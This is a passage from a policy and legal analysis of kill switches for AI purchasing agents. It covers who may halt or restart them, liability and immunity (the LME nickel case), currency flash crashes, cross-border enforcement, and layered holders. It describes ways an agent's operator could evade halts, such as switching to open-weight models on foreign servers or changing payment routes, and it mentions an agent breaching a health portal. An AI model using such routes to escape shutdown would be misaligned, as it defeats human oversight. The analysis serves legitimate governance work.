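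The principal should normally authorize the restart of its own agent, because it knows which orders it wanted. The holder that imposed the stop should confirm that the request comes from a person at the firm, since a hijacked agent could otherwise approve its own return. If the fault harmed others, for example by misleading sellers, the principal has a reason to restart too soon. In that case, someone who doesn't share in the profits should also agree, which excludes a marketplace that earns commission on the faulty orders.

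Somebody also has to decide in advance what happens if no one responds to an alarm. A single agent that has raised two alarms should stay stopped, because a mistaken halt would affect only one firm and its suppliers. A whole market should reopen at a fixed time unless a named official extends the halt and gives a reason, because otherwise thousands of traders would have to wait for one person to respond.

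## Liability and immunity for those who halt or fail to halt

The holder of a kill switch causes someone a financial loss if it stops a sound agent or lets a faulty one run. The law determines how much of each loss the holder has to pay, which affects how sure it will want to be before it halts an agent.

### How sure a holder should be

Suppose a marketplace suspects that an agent is faulty. Let *p* be the probability that it is right, *W* the cost of a wrongful halt and *L* the cost of a missed one. If the marketplace stops the agent, it is mistaken with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*)*W*. If it does nothing, the expected cost is *pL*. Halting is better when *pL* > (1 − *p*)*W*, which rearranges to

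*p* > *W* / (*W* + *L*).

The threshold is 10% when *W* = $100,000 and *L* = $900,000. A marketplace that halts agents at exactly this threshold will stop nine sound agents for every faulty one and do no worse than if it had waited.

Halting the manufacturer's purchasing agent for an hour costs $100 if the halt is a mistake and saves $360,000 if it isn't, so a 1 in 3,600 chance that something is wrong is enough to justify it. For the agent that bought $31 worth of eggs, the threshold is 76%. These thresholds assume that a halt prevents the whole loss. If half the money has already gone, a 10% threshold rises to 18%.

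A holder rarely bears both costs in full, and it will weigh only the part it bears.

| Share of *W* the holder bears | Share of *L* the holder bears | When it halts |
|---|---|---|
| All | All | Above 10% |
| All | A tenth | Above 53% |
| A tenth | All | Above 1% |
| A tenth | A tenth | Above 10% |
| None | Some | On any suspicion |
| Some | None | Never |

A holder that bears all of *W* and a tenth of *L* compares $100,000 with $90,000, so it will leave an agent running at a 40% chance of harm when it should halt it at 10%. Immunity for wrongful halts has the opposite effect, because a holder that loses nothing by halting can act on a rumor. Immunity for missed halts removes any financial reason to act. A holder with both immunities will act on other interests, such as its commissions or reputation.

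If a kill switch holder bears the same share of the losses from halting as of the losses from failing to halt, it has the right threshold for halting, whatever the size of that share. But a holder that bears only a tenth of each loss has only a tenth of the incentive to pay for good detection.

### What protects exchanges and clearinghouses

American stock exchanges regulate their own members under the SEC's supervision. Because they do a government agency's work without the government's immunity, courts have given them absolute immunity from damages for that work, including decisions to suspend trading in a stock and to cancel trades.

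The Eleventh Circuit set one limit on exchanges' immunity in *Weissman v. National Association of Securities Dealers, Inc* (2007). Steven Weissman had bought 82,800 shares of the telecoms company WorldCom for his children and lost almost all of the investment when the company collapsed. He sued the Nasdaq exchange over advertisements that promoted WorldCom, saying that Nasdaq earned more when people traded WorldCom's shares. The court held that Nasdaq was immune for passing on WorldCom's fraudulent accounts but not for the advertisements, because promoting a stock is private business. Four judges dissented over one newspaper advertisement, which they thought had only told investors about Nasdaq's listing standards.

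In 2017 another appeals court extended this reasoning to services that exchanges sell. Investors claimed that several exchanges had misled them about products for high-frequency traders, and the court held that the exchanges were not immune, according to Justia's *City of Providence v. BATS Global Markets, Inc* (2017). The products included private data feeds and co-location, which lets a customer put its computers next to the exchange's. Courthouse News quotes the judges as saying that neither had anything to do with the exchanges' regulatory work. *Stock Exchange Immunity Erodes as Biz Models Evolve* (2018), an article by the law firm Foley & Lardner, reports that exchanges increasingly face lawsuits over how they make money.

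Exchanges remain well protected when they halt trading because courts look at what the exchange did, not why. An exchange that suspended trading in a stock out of spite would probably still be immune, since suspending trading is a regulatory act. The courts reason that every disappointed trader would otherwise allege a bad motive.

Under the Commodity Exchange Act, a trader can sue an American futures exchange for acting or failing to act, but must show that the exchange acted in bad faith and that this caused the loss. In *Sam Wong & Son v. New York Mercantile Exchange* (1984), a federal appeals court accepted that a trader could show bad faith by proving that self-interest was the main reason for the exchange's decision, even if the decision was reasonable.

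British law is similar. Section 291 of the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000* protects recognized exchanges and clearinghouses, and their staff, from damages for anything "done or omitted" in their regulatory work unless they acted in bad faith or violated the Human Rights Act. It therefore covers failures to halt as well as wrongful halts.

### The nickel market on 8 March 2022

The London Metal Exchange (LME) case shows how this protection works when the sums are large. In early March 2022, just after Russia invaded Ukraine, buyers feared shortages, and nickel for delivery in three months cost about $27,000 to $29,000 a tonne. Several traders, including the Chinese nickel user Tsingshan, had taken large short positions, which lose money when the price rises. They bought nickel to limit their losses, which pushed the price higher. On 7 March it rose 69%, to about $48,000.

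The LME's electronic system had price bands, which rejected orders too far from the recent price. A team in Hong Kong ran the market overnight. The FCA later found that the team had learned to treat the bands as protection against typing errors and rogue algorithms, and to make sure genuine trades could go through. At about 4:49 on Tuesday morning, with nickel at $60,000 and traders complaining of rejected orders, the team switched the bands off. By 6:08 the price was $101,365. The team e-mailed notices of the rise to mailboxes that nobody read at night, and nobody phoned the senior managers, who were available.

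The LME's chief executive, Matthew Chamberlain, happened to wake at about 5:30 and check the nickel price. By 5:50 he had concluded that the market was disorderly, according to the Court of Appeal's *Elliott Associates LP v The London Metal Exchange* (2024). The LME suspended nickel trading at 8:15.

The exchange then had to decide what to do with the trades made since midnight. Its clearinghouse, LME Clear, calculated that if it used the prices from those trades, it would have to collect $19.75 billion in extra margin that morning. It expected at least five members to default. It would then have had to buy nickel to close their short positions, which would have raised the price and pushed more members into default, a sequence its chief executive called a "death spiral".

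At 12:05 the LME cancelled every nickel trade made since midnight, worth about $12 billion, according to Mining Weekly's *Hedge fund Elliott loses appeal against dismissal of LME nickel lawsuit*. Nickel trading resumed on 16 March.

### The lawsuits

Traders who had sold at the highest prices lost their profits. The American hedge fund Elliott put its loss at $456 million and the trading firm Jane Street at about $15 million, according to the High Court's *Elliott Associates LP v. The London Metal Exchange* (2023). Section 291 blocked an ordinary claim for damages, and Elliott did not allege bad faith, so the two firms relied on the human rights exception and argued that the LME had unlawfully taken their possessions.

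Elliott's best argument was that the LME had a milder option: letting the trades stand and calculating margin from Monday's closing price of $48,078, which would have required only $570 million. The Court of Appeal thought LME Clear had been right to refuse. If a buyer had agreed to pay $100,000 a tonne and then defaulted, LME Clear would still have owed the seller $100,000 for nickel worth perhaps $48,000, while holding deposits based on the lower figure.

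Three other parts of the judgment would matter to anyone who runs a market:

- The LME did not have to hear the traders first. A meeting would have taken much of the day, and the 8:15 notice had warned that the exchange might reverse trades, which gave them nearly four hours to object.
- Chamberlain did not need to know why the price had risen, or that his own staff had switched off the bands. An extreme rise with no economic explanation was enough.
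- The traders' contracts had always been subject to the LME's power to cancel. Using that power lawfully took nothing from them, although their rights "proved to be less valuable than Elliott had hoped".

The High Court dismissed both claims in November 2023. Only Elliott appealed, and it lost on 7 October 2024. The Supreme Court refused to hear the case on 29 January 2025 because it raised no arguable point of law, according to Financial News' *Elliott denied LME nickel crisis appeal at Supreme Court*. Three other groups of traders then dropped their claims, according to the London Metal Exchange's *Judicial review* page.

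### The fine for acting late

In March 2025 the FCA fined the LME £9.2 million, its first enforcement action against a British exchange. The fine concerned events before the halt. The LME had not trained its overnight staff to recognize that genuine trades can also make a market disorderly, or told them when to wake a manager. It had also published nothing about one of its two kinds of price band, and it took more than two months to tell the FCA that the bands had been switched off. The LME accepted the findings, which reduced the fine from £13.2 million.

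The exchange failed to halt trading in time, then took the drastic step of cancelling trades. Elliott made its trades between 4:23 and 8:07, so a suspension at 4:49 would have prevented all but the earliest and left far less to cancel. The fine was worth about $12 million, less than 3% of what Elliott said it had lost, and none of it went to the traders.

The LME was slow to halt trading even though it had good reason to act quickly. It faced almost no liability for stopping the market, and defaults would have hurt its own clearinghouse. It also had a written Kill Switch Procedure, under which the operations team could halt electronic trading once a senior manager approved. But the people on duty believed their job was to keep genuine trades moving, and the people who could declare the market disorderly were in bed. Changing who was liable for mistakes would not have fixed either problem.

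### Who could sue each holder in an agent market

No law gives a marketplace or a model developer that stops a purchasing agent the immunity an exchange has, but contracts provide much of the same protection. The table describes typical terms.

| Holder | Who sues over a wrongful halt | Who sues over a missed halt | What already limits the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal | Sellers whose orders it cancels | Sellers and others its agent harms | Little, unless its supply contracts allow cancellation |
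| Model developer | Customers it cuts off | Customers whose agents went wrong | Rights to suspend, no damages for lost profits, and a cap often set at a year's fees |
| Marketplace | The suspended buyer, and sellers who lost the sale | Buyers left with unwanted goods | Broad rights to suspend, and a low cap |
| Payment provider | Customers whose payments it refuses, and merchants it drops | The customer whose money left | The right to refuse, and in US commercial transfers a rule that usually limits damages to interest and expenses |
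| Clearinghouse | The member whose positions it closed | The surviving members, who share the loss | Rulebooks that usually exclude all but gross negligence or deliberate wrongdoing, and section 291 in Britain |
| Regulator | The firms it stopped, usually to overturn the order | Victims, who seldom succeed | Immunity under statute |

The principal has the least protection, and the payment-authorization rules often leave it with the loss too. That is reasonable because the principal knows the most about what its agent should be doing.

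The other holders' terms bind only their customers. A seller harmed by the manufacturer's agent has no contract with the agent's developer, and American and English courts seldom let a stranger recover purely financial losses caused by negligence. The holders furthest from the trade therefore face almost no liability for failing to halt an agent.

Suppose the manufacturer pays its developer $5,000 a month and the contract caps damages at a year's fees, or $60,000. If the developer wrongly halts the agent and the manufacturer loses $100,000, the developer pays at most $60,000. If it fails to halt the agent and the sellers lose $900,000, it probably pays nothing. Fear of lawsuits will therefore never lead it to halt the agent. If the contract also lets it suspend customers at will, a wrongful halt costs it only the lost fees, so its decision depends on those fees and its reputation. The fines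 in the AI Kill Switch Act would change this only for developers that lacked the required controls, failed to report an incident or disobeyed an order.

### The EU's Product Liability Directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, (EU) 2024/2853, makes one kind of missed halt more expensive. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product, even if it runs on a remote server. Anyone injured by a defective product can claim compensation from its manufacturer without proving negligence. The maker of a defective component, probably including the developer of a model inside an agent, can also be liable. Neither can exclude this liability by contract.

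The directive would not help the manufacturer whose agent overspent. Only people can claim, not companies, and only for death, injury, damage to property or loss of data. The directive excludes purely financial losses and damage to property or data used only for work. But if a household's agent ordered the wrong valve for a gas heater and the leak hurt somebody, the victim could sue. The European Commission also proposed a directive on liability for negligence involving AI, but announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal.

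Two provisions will affect how developers think about halts. A manufacturer can usually escape liability by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when it sold the product, but not if the defect came from software, or from a missing safety update, that was still within its control. The ability to supply updates counts as control, so a developer that serves its model from its own computers remains responsible for the model.

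Courts judging whether a product was defective may consider whether its maker recalled it or otherwise intervened for safety reasons. Withdrawing a model after an accident may therefore give the victim's lawyer useful evidence, although it does not by itself prove a defect. More accidents would usually be worse for the developer, but a cautious legal department might still delay the withdrawal by a few days, leaving the model running and risking them.

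### Does having a kill switch make a party liable?

Some firms fear that courts will blame them for failing to stop an agent if they have a kill switch, so they think they are safer without one. The history of online message boards supports this fear. In 1991 the online service CompuServe escaped liability for a defamatory publication because it didn't review what it carried. In 1995 a New York court held that Prodigy, another online service, could be liable for a user's post, largely because Prodigy moderated its boards. These rulings gave other services a reason to stop moderating. Congress removed that incentive the next year with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects services that remove material in good faith and, with some exceptions, services that leave it up.

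A company can also be held liable for lacking adequate means to stop. In 2011 a US appeals court upheld an award of $1.5 million to Carlos Osorio, who badly injured his hand on a table saw. He argued that the saw was defective because it lacked a sensor that stops the blade when it touches skin. Knight Capital paid its $12 million penalty for lacking controls that the market access rule required. European law requires an exchange to be able to halt trading, and the FCA punished the LME for how it had set up and operated its controls.

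The fear that holding a kill switch creates liability is justified where the law ties responsibility to control but doesn't require anyone to have control. It is not justified where the law requires a kill switch or treats its absence as a defect. Outside financial markets, trading agents are mostly in the first situation. A short statute requiring marketplaces and developers to be able to suspend an account would move them into the second.

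Developers of hosted models necessarily have a kill switch, because they can always refuse a request. They could give it up by publishing the model's weights, but they would then lose much of their revenue. They can, however, easily avoid knowing that something is wrong. A developer that doesn't look for runaway agents can truthfully say it didn't know about them, while one that looks and misses a case has created a record of its failure. A badly designed liability rule is therefore more likely to discourage monitoring than to remove kill switches.

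### Ordinary negligence or immunity with review

Under ordinary negligence, a holder would pay damages whenever it acted less carefully than a reasonable holder would. If courts applied this rule perfectly both to wrongful halts and to wrongful failures to halt, and everyone harmed could sue, holders would halt at the right threshold. The rule would also compensate people who were harmed, which immunity doesn't. The FCA's findings suggest that traders might have had a good claim against the LME for leaving its market unprotected overnight.

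Courts would apply a liability rule unevenly to halts and missed halts. The owner of a wrongly halted agent knows who stopped it and has a contract to sue on, while the victims of a missed halt often have no relationship with the holder and no claim against it. Judges also see the case after it is known whether the agent was sound. Even if 10% was the correct threshold for halting, a holder that halted nine sound agents for every faulty one would have to persuade nine courts that it had been right. Chamberlain had about four hours to decide whether to cancel the trades. If he had expected the LME to face claims of nearly $500 million, he might well have let them stand and risked the defaults.

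Immunity is the better rule for quick halts, but it works in finance partly because others check the exchange. The SEC does this in the United States, while in Britain traders could challenge the LME in court and the FCA could punish it. A marketplace has no comparable supervisor and may sell a competing shopping assistant. The absolute immunity of American stock exchanges ignores motive, so it would cover a marketplace that excluded a rival's agent to protect its own sales. The bad-faith standard would at least let a developer such as Perplexity try to prove that this had happened.

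A reasonable compromise would protect a holder from damages for the first 24 hours of a halt if it acted in good faith, told the owner why, and kept the evidence. After that, the holder would have to either lift the halt or have a person review it and accept ordinary negligence liability for continuing. In the example of a sound agent whose owner loses $100 an hour, the owner could lose at most $2,400 without compensation. A marketplace might abuse this by halting the same agent every other day, so the protection should cover only one halt of an agent on the same evidence.

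A holder that fails to halt an agent should be liable if it ignored a specific warning, such as a manager's call telling the bank that her firm has revoked its agent's authority. Holders would then have a reason to avoid receiving warnings, so the law would also have to require them to provide a contact that somebody answers at night.

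## Markets with no central authority to halt them

The London Metal Exchange could suspend nickel trading and cancel a morning's trades because all of that trading took place under its rules. Nobody can do either for the dollar or the pound, because currencies trade on many venues in many countries, as AI agents may. The currency market has already had price crashes that nobody could halt.

### Why nobody can halt the currency market

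Dealers traded $9.6 trillion of currencies a day in April 2025, according to the Bank for International Settlements survey *OTC foreign exchange turnover in April 2025* (2025). About $3 trillion of this was spot trading, the exchange of one currency for another at the current price. Cross-border trades made up 63% of all trading. Central banks and other authorities in 52 jurisdictions collected the figures from more than 1,100 dealers.

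Currency dealers mostly trade directly with each other and with their customers. They also use some 60 or 70 electronic platforms, according to BIS's *The sterling 'flash event' of 7 October 2016* (2017). No rule requires a spot platform to be able to halt trading. Two of the main ones, EBS and Thomson Reuters Matching, checked orders beforehand but had no circuit breakers. Dealers also have no duty to quote prices, so each one decides when to stop quoting.

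Suppose the Bank of England wanted to stop spot trading in sterling. It could pressure dealers in Britain, which handles about 38% of all currency trading, but a bank in Singapore could keep selling pounds to a fund in New York. Britain, the United States, Singapore and Hong Kong together handle three quarters of currency trading. Even if all four acted at once, anyone desperate to sell would move to the remaining quarter, where there are fewer buyers.

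### The Swiss franc, 15 January 2015

The Swiss National Bank had kept the euro from falling below 1.20 francs for more than three years. At 9:30 London time on 15 January 2015, it gave up this floor without warning. The franc rose about 41% in 20 minutes, then lost more than 60% of that gain in the next 20.

When the Swiss franc was de-pegged, automated dealers stopped quoting prices and the futures exchange CME halted trading. Trading in franc options "practically halted" without anyone ordering it, according to a Bank of England paper quoted in niepelt.ch's *How Derivatives Markets Responded to the De-Pegging of the Swiss Franc*. *Judgment day* (Breedon, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that trading algorithms had made the market worse by withdrawing and by adding price swings that carried no information. The Swiss National Bank did not intervene at first, and then helped more by signalling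 than by trading. BIS reports that the bank offered to trade within a price range, which gave other traders the confidence to return. A central bank can do this because it can create as many francs as it needs, an option that a marketplace for goods such as air filters does not have.

Brokers that served individuals lost heavily. A customer might deposit $2,000 and bet $50,000 that the franc will fall. If the franc rises and the bet loses 20%, the loss is $10,000, which is $8,000 more than the deposit, and the broker has to collect the difference or bear it. Brokers try to prevent this by closing a position when the deposit runs low, but that requires somebody to trade with, and the automated dealers had withdrawn.

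FXCM, the largest American online broker for individual currency traders, said its customers owed it $225 million (Gandel, 2015, *Individual investors lose more than $400 million on bad Swiss currency bets*). Interactive Brokers faced $120 million in losses and Britain's IG Group nearly $50 million, while another British broker, Alpari, became insolvent. The New Zealand dealer Global Brokers NZ went out of business (InvestmentNews, 2015, *U.S. retail foreign-exchange brokers cracking under Swiss shock*). The SEC halted trading in FXCM's shares the next day, but no one could halt trading in the Swiss franc, which had caused the losses.

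### Sterling, 7 October 2016

The pound fell about 9% against the dollar shortly after midnight London time, when few people trade it. Sterling futures at CME had automatic pauses and a daily price limit, while spot trading had neither.

| London time | CME futures | Spot market |
|---|---|---|
| 00:07:03 to 00:07:11 | Open | The pound falls from $1.2600 to $1.2494 |
| 00:07:15 | A ten-second pause begins | The gap between buying and selling prices widens sharply |
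| 00:07:29 | Price hits the daily limit and cannot go below $1.2217 | The fall continues |
| 00:07:34 | At the limit | $1.20, with no buy orders left on several platforms |
| 00:07:41 | At the limit | $1.1491 on Thomson Reuters, and lower elsewhere |
| 00:09:29 | A two-minute halt begins | Only small trades are possible, at poor prices |
| 00:11:57 | A second ten-second pause begins | Trading remains difficult |
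| About 00:20 | Open | About 2.2% below the starting price |

BIS could not isolate the effect of the first pause because the price had already fallen sharply before it began. But it concluded that the CME halts "may have further amplified" the disorder in the spot market. Some automated dealers rely on CME for price data and to offset their risk, so when CME stopped, they widened the gap between their buying and selling prices or withdrew. Other dealers watched their competitors' prices and did the same. The dealers' own halts lasted from two to 30 minutes, and many firms needed a manager's approval to restart.

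CME's halts were at most one of several causes of the fall. BIS put more weight on automatic selling, including by banks hedging options they had sold. It estimated that hedging and customers' standing orders could have required sales of up to £3.5 billion, while only about £2 billion traded on CME and Thomson Reuters in the ten minutes around the fall.

CME's five-second pause in May 2010 worked better than its 2016 pauses in sterling trading, since buyers returned during it. One likely reason is that the large seller in 2010 was trading on CME itself. CME normally handled only about 5% to 10% of sterling trading, so its 2016 pauses left most sellers free to keep selling and took away information that buyers needed.

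A marketplace that closes while others stay open could have the same effect on agents that use its prices as a benchmark. It could reduce the harm by continuing to publish its last prices, marked as halted, with the reason for the halt. Agents elsewhere would then know that the benchmark was out of date and that demand had not simply vanished.

Nobody had the authority to cancel the worst trades afterward either, as exchange officials had done with shares in 2010. In 2016 traders could only cancel or reprice individual trades by agreement. They could not settle on an official lowest price, which some derivatives depend on, because they feared that discussing it would break competition or conduct rules.

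### What currency traders use instead of a halt

Markets with no central authority rely mainly on each dealer's own limits. An automated dealer stops quoting when its losses reach a set amount, or when its price data look out of date or implausible. These limits protected individual firms well in the sterling flash crash of 2016. No systemically important institution suffered a material loss, and several traders credited lessons from the Swiss franc's surge in 2015. But BIS warned that if every dealer becomes quicker to withdraw, the next crash could be worse for everyone who still needs to trade.

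The FX Global Code, maintained by the Global Foreign Exchange Committee (GFXC), is meant to influence how firms behave before a crash. Central banks and market participants from 20 jurisdictions drew up its 55 voluntary principles of good practice, according to GFXC's *FX Global Code*. By December 2024, public registers listed 1,328 statements of commitment to the code, according to the committee's minutes (GFXC, 2024). BIS thought the sterling crash held lessons for the code, such as asking firms to consider the disruption their trading might cause and to prepare their algorithms for losing price data. A firm that ignores the code may lose business, but the committee cannot bar it from trading.

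A third safeguard, CLS, deals with what happens after a trade. In 1974 the German regulator closed Bankhaus Herstatt, a bank that had made ruinous currency bets. CLS's *BIS Triennial Survey 2025* explains that Herstatt's trading partners had already paid it in German marks but had not yet received their dollars. The regulator was right to stop an insolvent bank, but it did so before those transactions were complete.

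CLS, a settlement institution that opened in 2002 and covered 18 currencies in 2025, prevents one side of a trade from paying without being paid, because it releases each side's payment only if the other side has paid too. This method accounted for 36% of currency settlement in April 2025, according to *Uncovering FX settlement risk* (2026). Another 54% went through methods that reduce the risk without removing it, and the remaining 10%, more than $1.4 trillion a day, had no such protection. CLS doesn't stop anyone from trading, and it would settle a sale of pounds at $1.15 just as it would one at $1.26. But the holder of a kill switch can halt a trader with less harm if no trade is left half paid.

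### One purchasing agent, five countries

Suppose the manufacturer is in Germany. Its agent runs on an American developer's model, buys on a marketplace in Singapore and pays through a British provider. Most of the sellers are in Vietnam. The agent starts placing 30 unwanted orders a minute. Nobody answers the phone at the manufacturer, and the sellers are shipping goods they may have to take back.

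| Authorities in | Whom they can order directly | What stops | What can continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | The manufacturer | The agent, once somebody there acts | Orders already sent |
| United States | The developer | The model's answers | The agent, on a backup model |
| Singapore | The marketplace | Orders placed there | Orders sent straight to sellers |
| Britain | The payment provider | Charges through that provider | Payment by another route |
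| Vietnam | The sellers | Shipments | The agent and its orders |

A government can enforce an order when it can fine the recipient, withdraw its license or seize its assets. Courts often enforce foreign judgments for money owed between private parties, but they generally don't enforce another government's regulatory orders. The sellers at risk are in Vietnam, but its authorities have the least power over the agent. Vietnam's AI law lets an agency require a suspension, but a German manufacturer with no business in Vietnam can ignore the order. If Vietnam asked Singapore for help and the request took a day, the agent could order another $8.64 million of goods in that time.

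Companies that operate abroad are easier to reach. An American developer that sells its model in the European Union falls under the EU AI Act, so the Commission could ask it to withdraw the model there. The United States can reach further. In June 2026, one order to Anthropic took Fable 5 offline worldwide, and a German manufacturer using it would have had no say. Countries that host the large developers and payment networks can therefore halt agents almost anywhere, while countries where the damage occurs often have to ask those host countries to act. Australia was in the latter position in 2026, when an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal.

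### Ways around a national order

The payment companies' planned Know Your Agent framework could help a foreign marketplace find the right person to call, but if one network removed an agent, the others wouldn't have to do the same. A new subsidiary abroad would also start with a clean record, unless the marketplace checks who owns it.

If the American developer refuses the manufacturer's requests, the manufacturer can download an open-weight model and run it on a server in Brazil. An order to the server's owner binds only that owner, and the manufacturer can copy the model to a third country within hours. Anyone who wants to stop the agent then has to go to the sellers and whoever moves its money, because the agent can't replace them as easily.

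The manufacturer can also change its payment route, such as from cards to bank transfers, a local wallet or stablecoins. Some of these routes still pass through one company with worldwide reach. Denton names SWIFT, the Belgian network that carries payment messages between banks. In March 2022 the EU barred it from serving seven Russian banks, which made it harder for banks everywhere to deal with them. But cutting off a whole bank because of one customer's faulty agent would be out of proportion. A stablecoin issuer could freeze only the agent's wallet, wherever its owner lives, but would answer mainly to the courts of its own country. Denton argues that agents must eventually exchange cryptocurrency for ordinary money, but this is less reassuring across borders, since an agent needs only one exchange, in one country, willing to serve it.

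### What governments had agreed by late 2026

After President Trump and President Xi met in September 2026, the White House announced a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), from the Greek outlet InfoCom, notes that the announcement gave no starting date and did not define which incidents the channel covers or what the two sides must tell each other. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue had begun and the two countries were establishing the channel, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

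The planned US-China AI incident channel is meant to let each side warn the other promptly. It would give neither government the power to halt anything in the other's territory. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on China and technology, said each government would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents, and both would then have to agree on a threshold for passing the reports on. He thought an agent breaking into websites in either country was a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. A problem with a manufacturer's surplus air filters would be very unlikely to qualify.

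Even if a government were warned promptly, it would still have to find its own way to stop the agent, and the United States still has no statute for that.

Bessent also said that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement from the talks included this. Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, so a treaty that let foreigners halt American systems looks unlikely. The EU comes closest to having a public authority that can halt AI across borders, since a Commission request to withdraw a model would cover 27 countries.

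### Coordinated halts, shared suspensions and private limits

A coordinated halt would stop agents everywhere at once, so none could escape by moving to another market. It would need a common trigger, somebody with authority to declare it, and protection from competition law, which deterred currency traders from agreeing even on a single price. If a few large marketplaces stayed out, the result could resemble the sterling flash crash of 2016, when the remaining trade crowded into venues that had lost their best source of prices. The case for a coordinated halt is strongest when a model used by agents around the world has a fault, but if one developer serves that model, it can shut the model down everywhere without a treaty.

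Recognizing each other's suspensions requires less of governments and companies, but the main danger is that one country's politics would spread to the rest. If Singapore automatically honored every American suspension, an order aimed at foreign users could shut a German firm out of a Singaporean marketplace for no reason that Singapore accepts. When a manufacturer withdraws its own agent's authority, however, no foreign marketplace has a good reason to keep accepting the agent's orders, so all of them should honor the withdrawal automatically. They should treat a suspension by anyone else as cautiously as an entry on a shared suspension list.

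Each party can set its own limits without an agreement with the others, and such limits look more reliable for purchasing agents than they were for currency brokers. The brokers in 2015 needed a trading partner to close a losing position, whereas a payment provider can enforce a spending limit by refusing the next charge. If the British provider limits the manufacturer to $4,000 a day, the agent can't spend more than that through it, whatever happens in the other four countries.

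That limit protects the manufacturer, but a Vietnamese seller may still ship goods against a charge that the provider then refuses. Sellers can protect themselves much as CLS protects currency traders, by shipping only once the money is in escrow or the payment is final. Many would then lose sales to buyers who expect to pay in 30 days, and a small seller competing for a foreign customer may not feel able to insist on such terms.

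## Several holders at once: backup, conflict and single points of failure

The German manufacturer's agent depends on companies in several countries, and each can halt part of its work. If one company misses a fault, another may catch it. But every additional holder can stop a working agent by mistake, and the holders may disagree about when to stop an agent or let it restart.

### The arithmetic of combined stops

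Suppose that any one of five holders can stop an agent. Each misses a needed halt 30% of the time and wrongly halts a sound agent 2% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The chance that all five miss a needed halt is the product of their miss rates, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains for layers of security. That product is 0.3⁵, or 0.24%. But the chance that at least one of them wrongly halts a sound agent is 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6%.

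A market could instead require several holders to agree.

| Who must order the halt | Needed halts missed | Sound agents wrongly halted |
|---|---|---|
| A single holder, with no backup | 30% | 2% |
| Any one of five | 0.24% | 9.6% |
| Any two of five | 3.1% | 0.38% |
| Any three of five | 16.3% | 0.008% |

Requiring two of the five holders to agree produces fewer wrongful halts and fewer missed faults than relying on a single holder. Whether it is also better than letting any one of the five act depends on what each error costs. Suppose 100 of 1,000 suspicious bursts of orders are real faults. Compared with letting any one holder act, requiring two avoids about 83 wrongful halts but misses about three more faults, so it is better unless a missed fault costs more than about 29 times as much as a wrongful halt.

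For the purchasing agent, an hour's missed halt costs 3,600 times as much as a wrongful one ($360,000 against $100), so any holder should be able to stop it alone. A marketplace might also want to suspend all 1,000 agents that run on one model because it suspects a fault that would affect five of them. A mistaken suspension would cost the owners $100,000 an hour and a missed fault $1.8 million, only 18 times as much, so a second holder should have to agree. If the second holder takes ten minutes to reply, the five faulty agents spend another $300,000, so the marketplace should limit the agents' order rates while it waits.

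### When holders fail together

The 0.24% figure holds only if the holders fail for unrelated reasons. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws lessons from the Large Hadron Collider, warns that two safety barriers may rely on the same sensor, power supply, network or software. Let *q* be the chance that a shared cause defeats every holder, and *m* the chance that they all miss for separate reasons. The chance that nobody stops the agent is then *q* + (1 − *q*)*m*. With *m* at 0.24%, a 1% chance of a shared cause raises the total to 1.24%, about five times as high. Adding a sixth holder with the same weakness can't bring the total below 1%.

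In agent markets, a payment provider and a marketplace might buy the same fraud detector. If all five holders relied on one detector alone, they would behave like a single holder, missing 30% of faults and wrongly halting 2% of sound agents. The wrongful halts would be rarer than with five independent holders but harder to escape, because the manufacturer couldn't switch to another marketplace or card.

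The holders might also run their kill switches on the same cloud service. If their systems block everything when that service fails, an outage stops every agent. If they let everything through, nobody can stop a faulty agent until the service returns. It would be safer for the payment provider to enforce a small daily spending limit from separate machines, so that agents could still make ordinary purchases during an outage.

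Buying from different suppliers helps less than one might expect. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment in which the computer scientists Knight and Leveson compared programs that different people had written independently to do the same job. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would explain, because people with similar training make similar mistakes. Other researchers repeated the experiment with 48 programs that AI coding agents had written using 23 models, and again found many shared failures. The paper adds that for many pairs of models, errors become more alike as the models improve. According to Clubic's *Que faire si l'IA part en vrille ?*, the US agencies' October guide to incidents with AI agents advises using several monitoring models, ideally from different families. Shared errors limit how much a firm gains from following that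 advice.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, reach a similar conclusion about techniques for making AI systems safe. If ten safeguards each fail 10% of the time, all ten fail at once one time in ten billion if their failures are independent, but 10% of the time if their failures always coincide. They therefore argue that researchers should often prefer a weaker technique that fails in different circumstances. For example, suppose a marketplace misses 30% of faults. Adding a detector that misses 20% of faults, all of which the marketplace also misses, leaves 20% uncaught. Phoning the principal instead, which fails 40% of the time for unrelated reasons, leaves 12% uncaught.

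### The purchasing agent, minute by minute

The table compares the holders when each acts alone against the faulty agent, which spends $6,000 a minute. The delays are assumptions, and the clearinghouse's delay follows from a $100,000 limit on the orders it guarantees.

| Holder | Acts after | Spent by then | What it sees | Narrowest stop | Loss it bears | Openness to abuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
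| Payment provider | 5 minutes | $30,000 | Amount, time and payee of each charge | One agent's payment token | Some fraud and credit losses | High, since governments and campaigners can press it |
| Marketplace | 10 minutes | $60,000 | Both sides of trades on its own venue | A rate limit on one account | Little, and it earns commission on bad orders | High, since it may exclude rivals' agents |
| Clearinghouse | 17 minutes | $100,000 | What each member owes | One member's new trades | Part of what the member's deposit doesn't cover | Moderate, since sudden margin calls can force out sound traders |
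| Model developer | 20 minutes | $120,000 | Requests and draft orders | One customer's key | Almost none | High, since it may cut off competitors or yield to a government |
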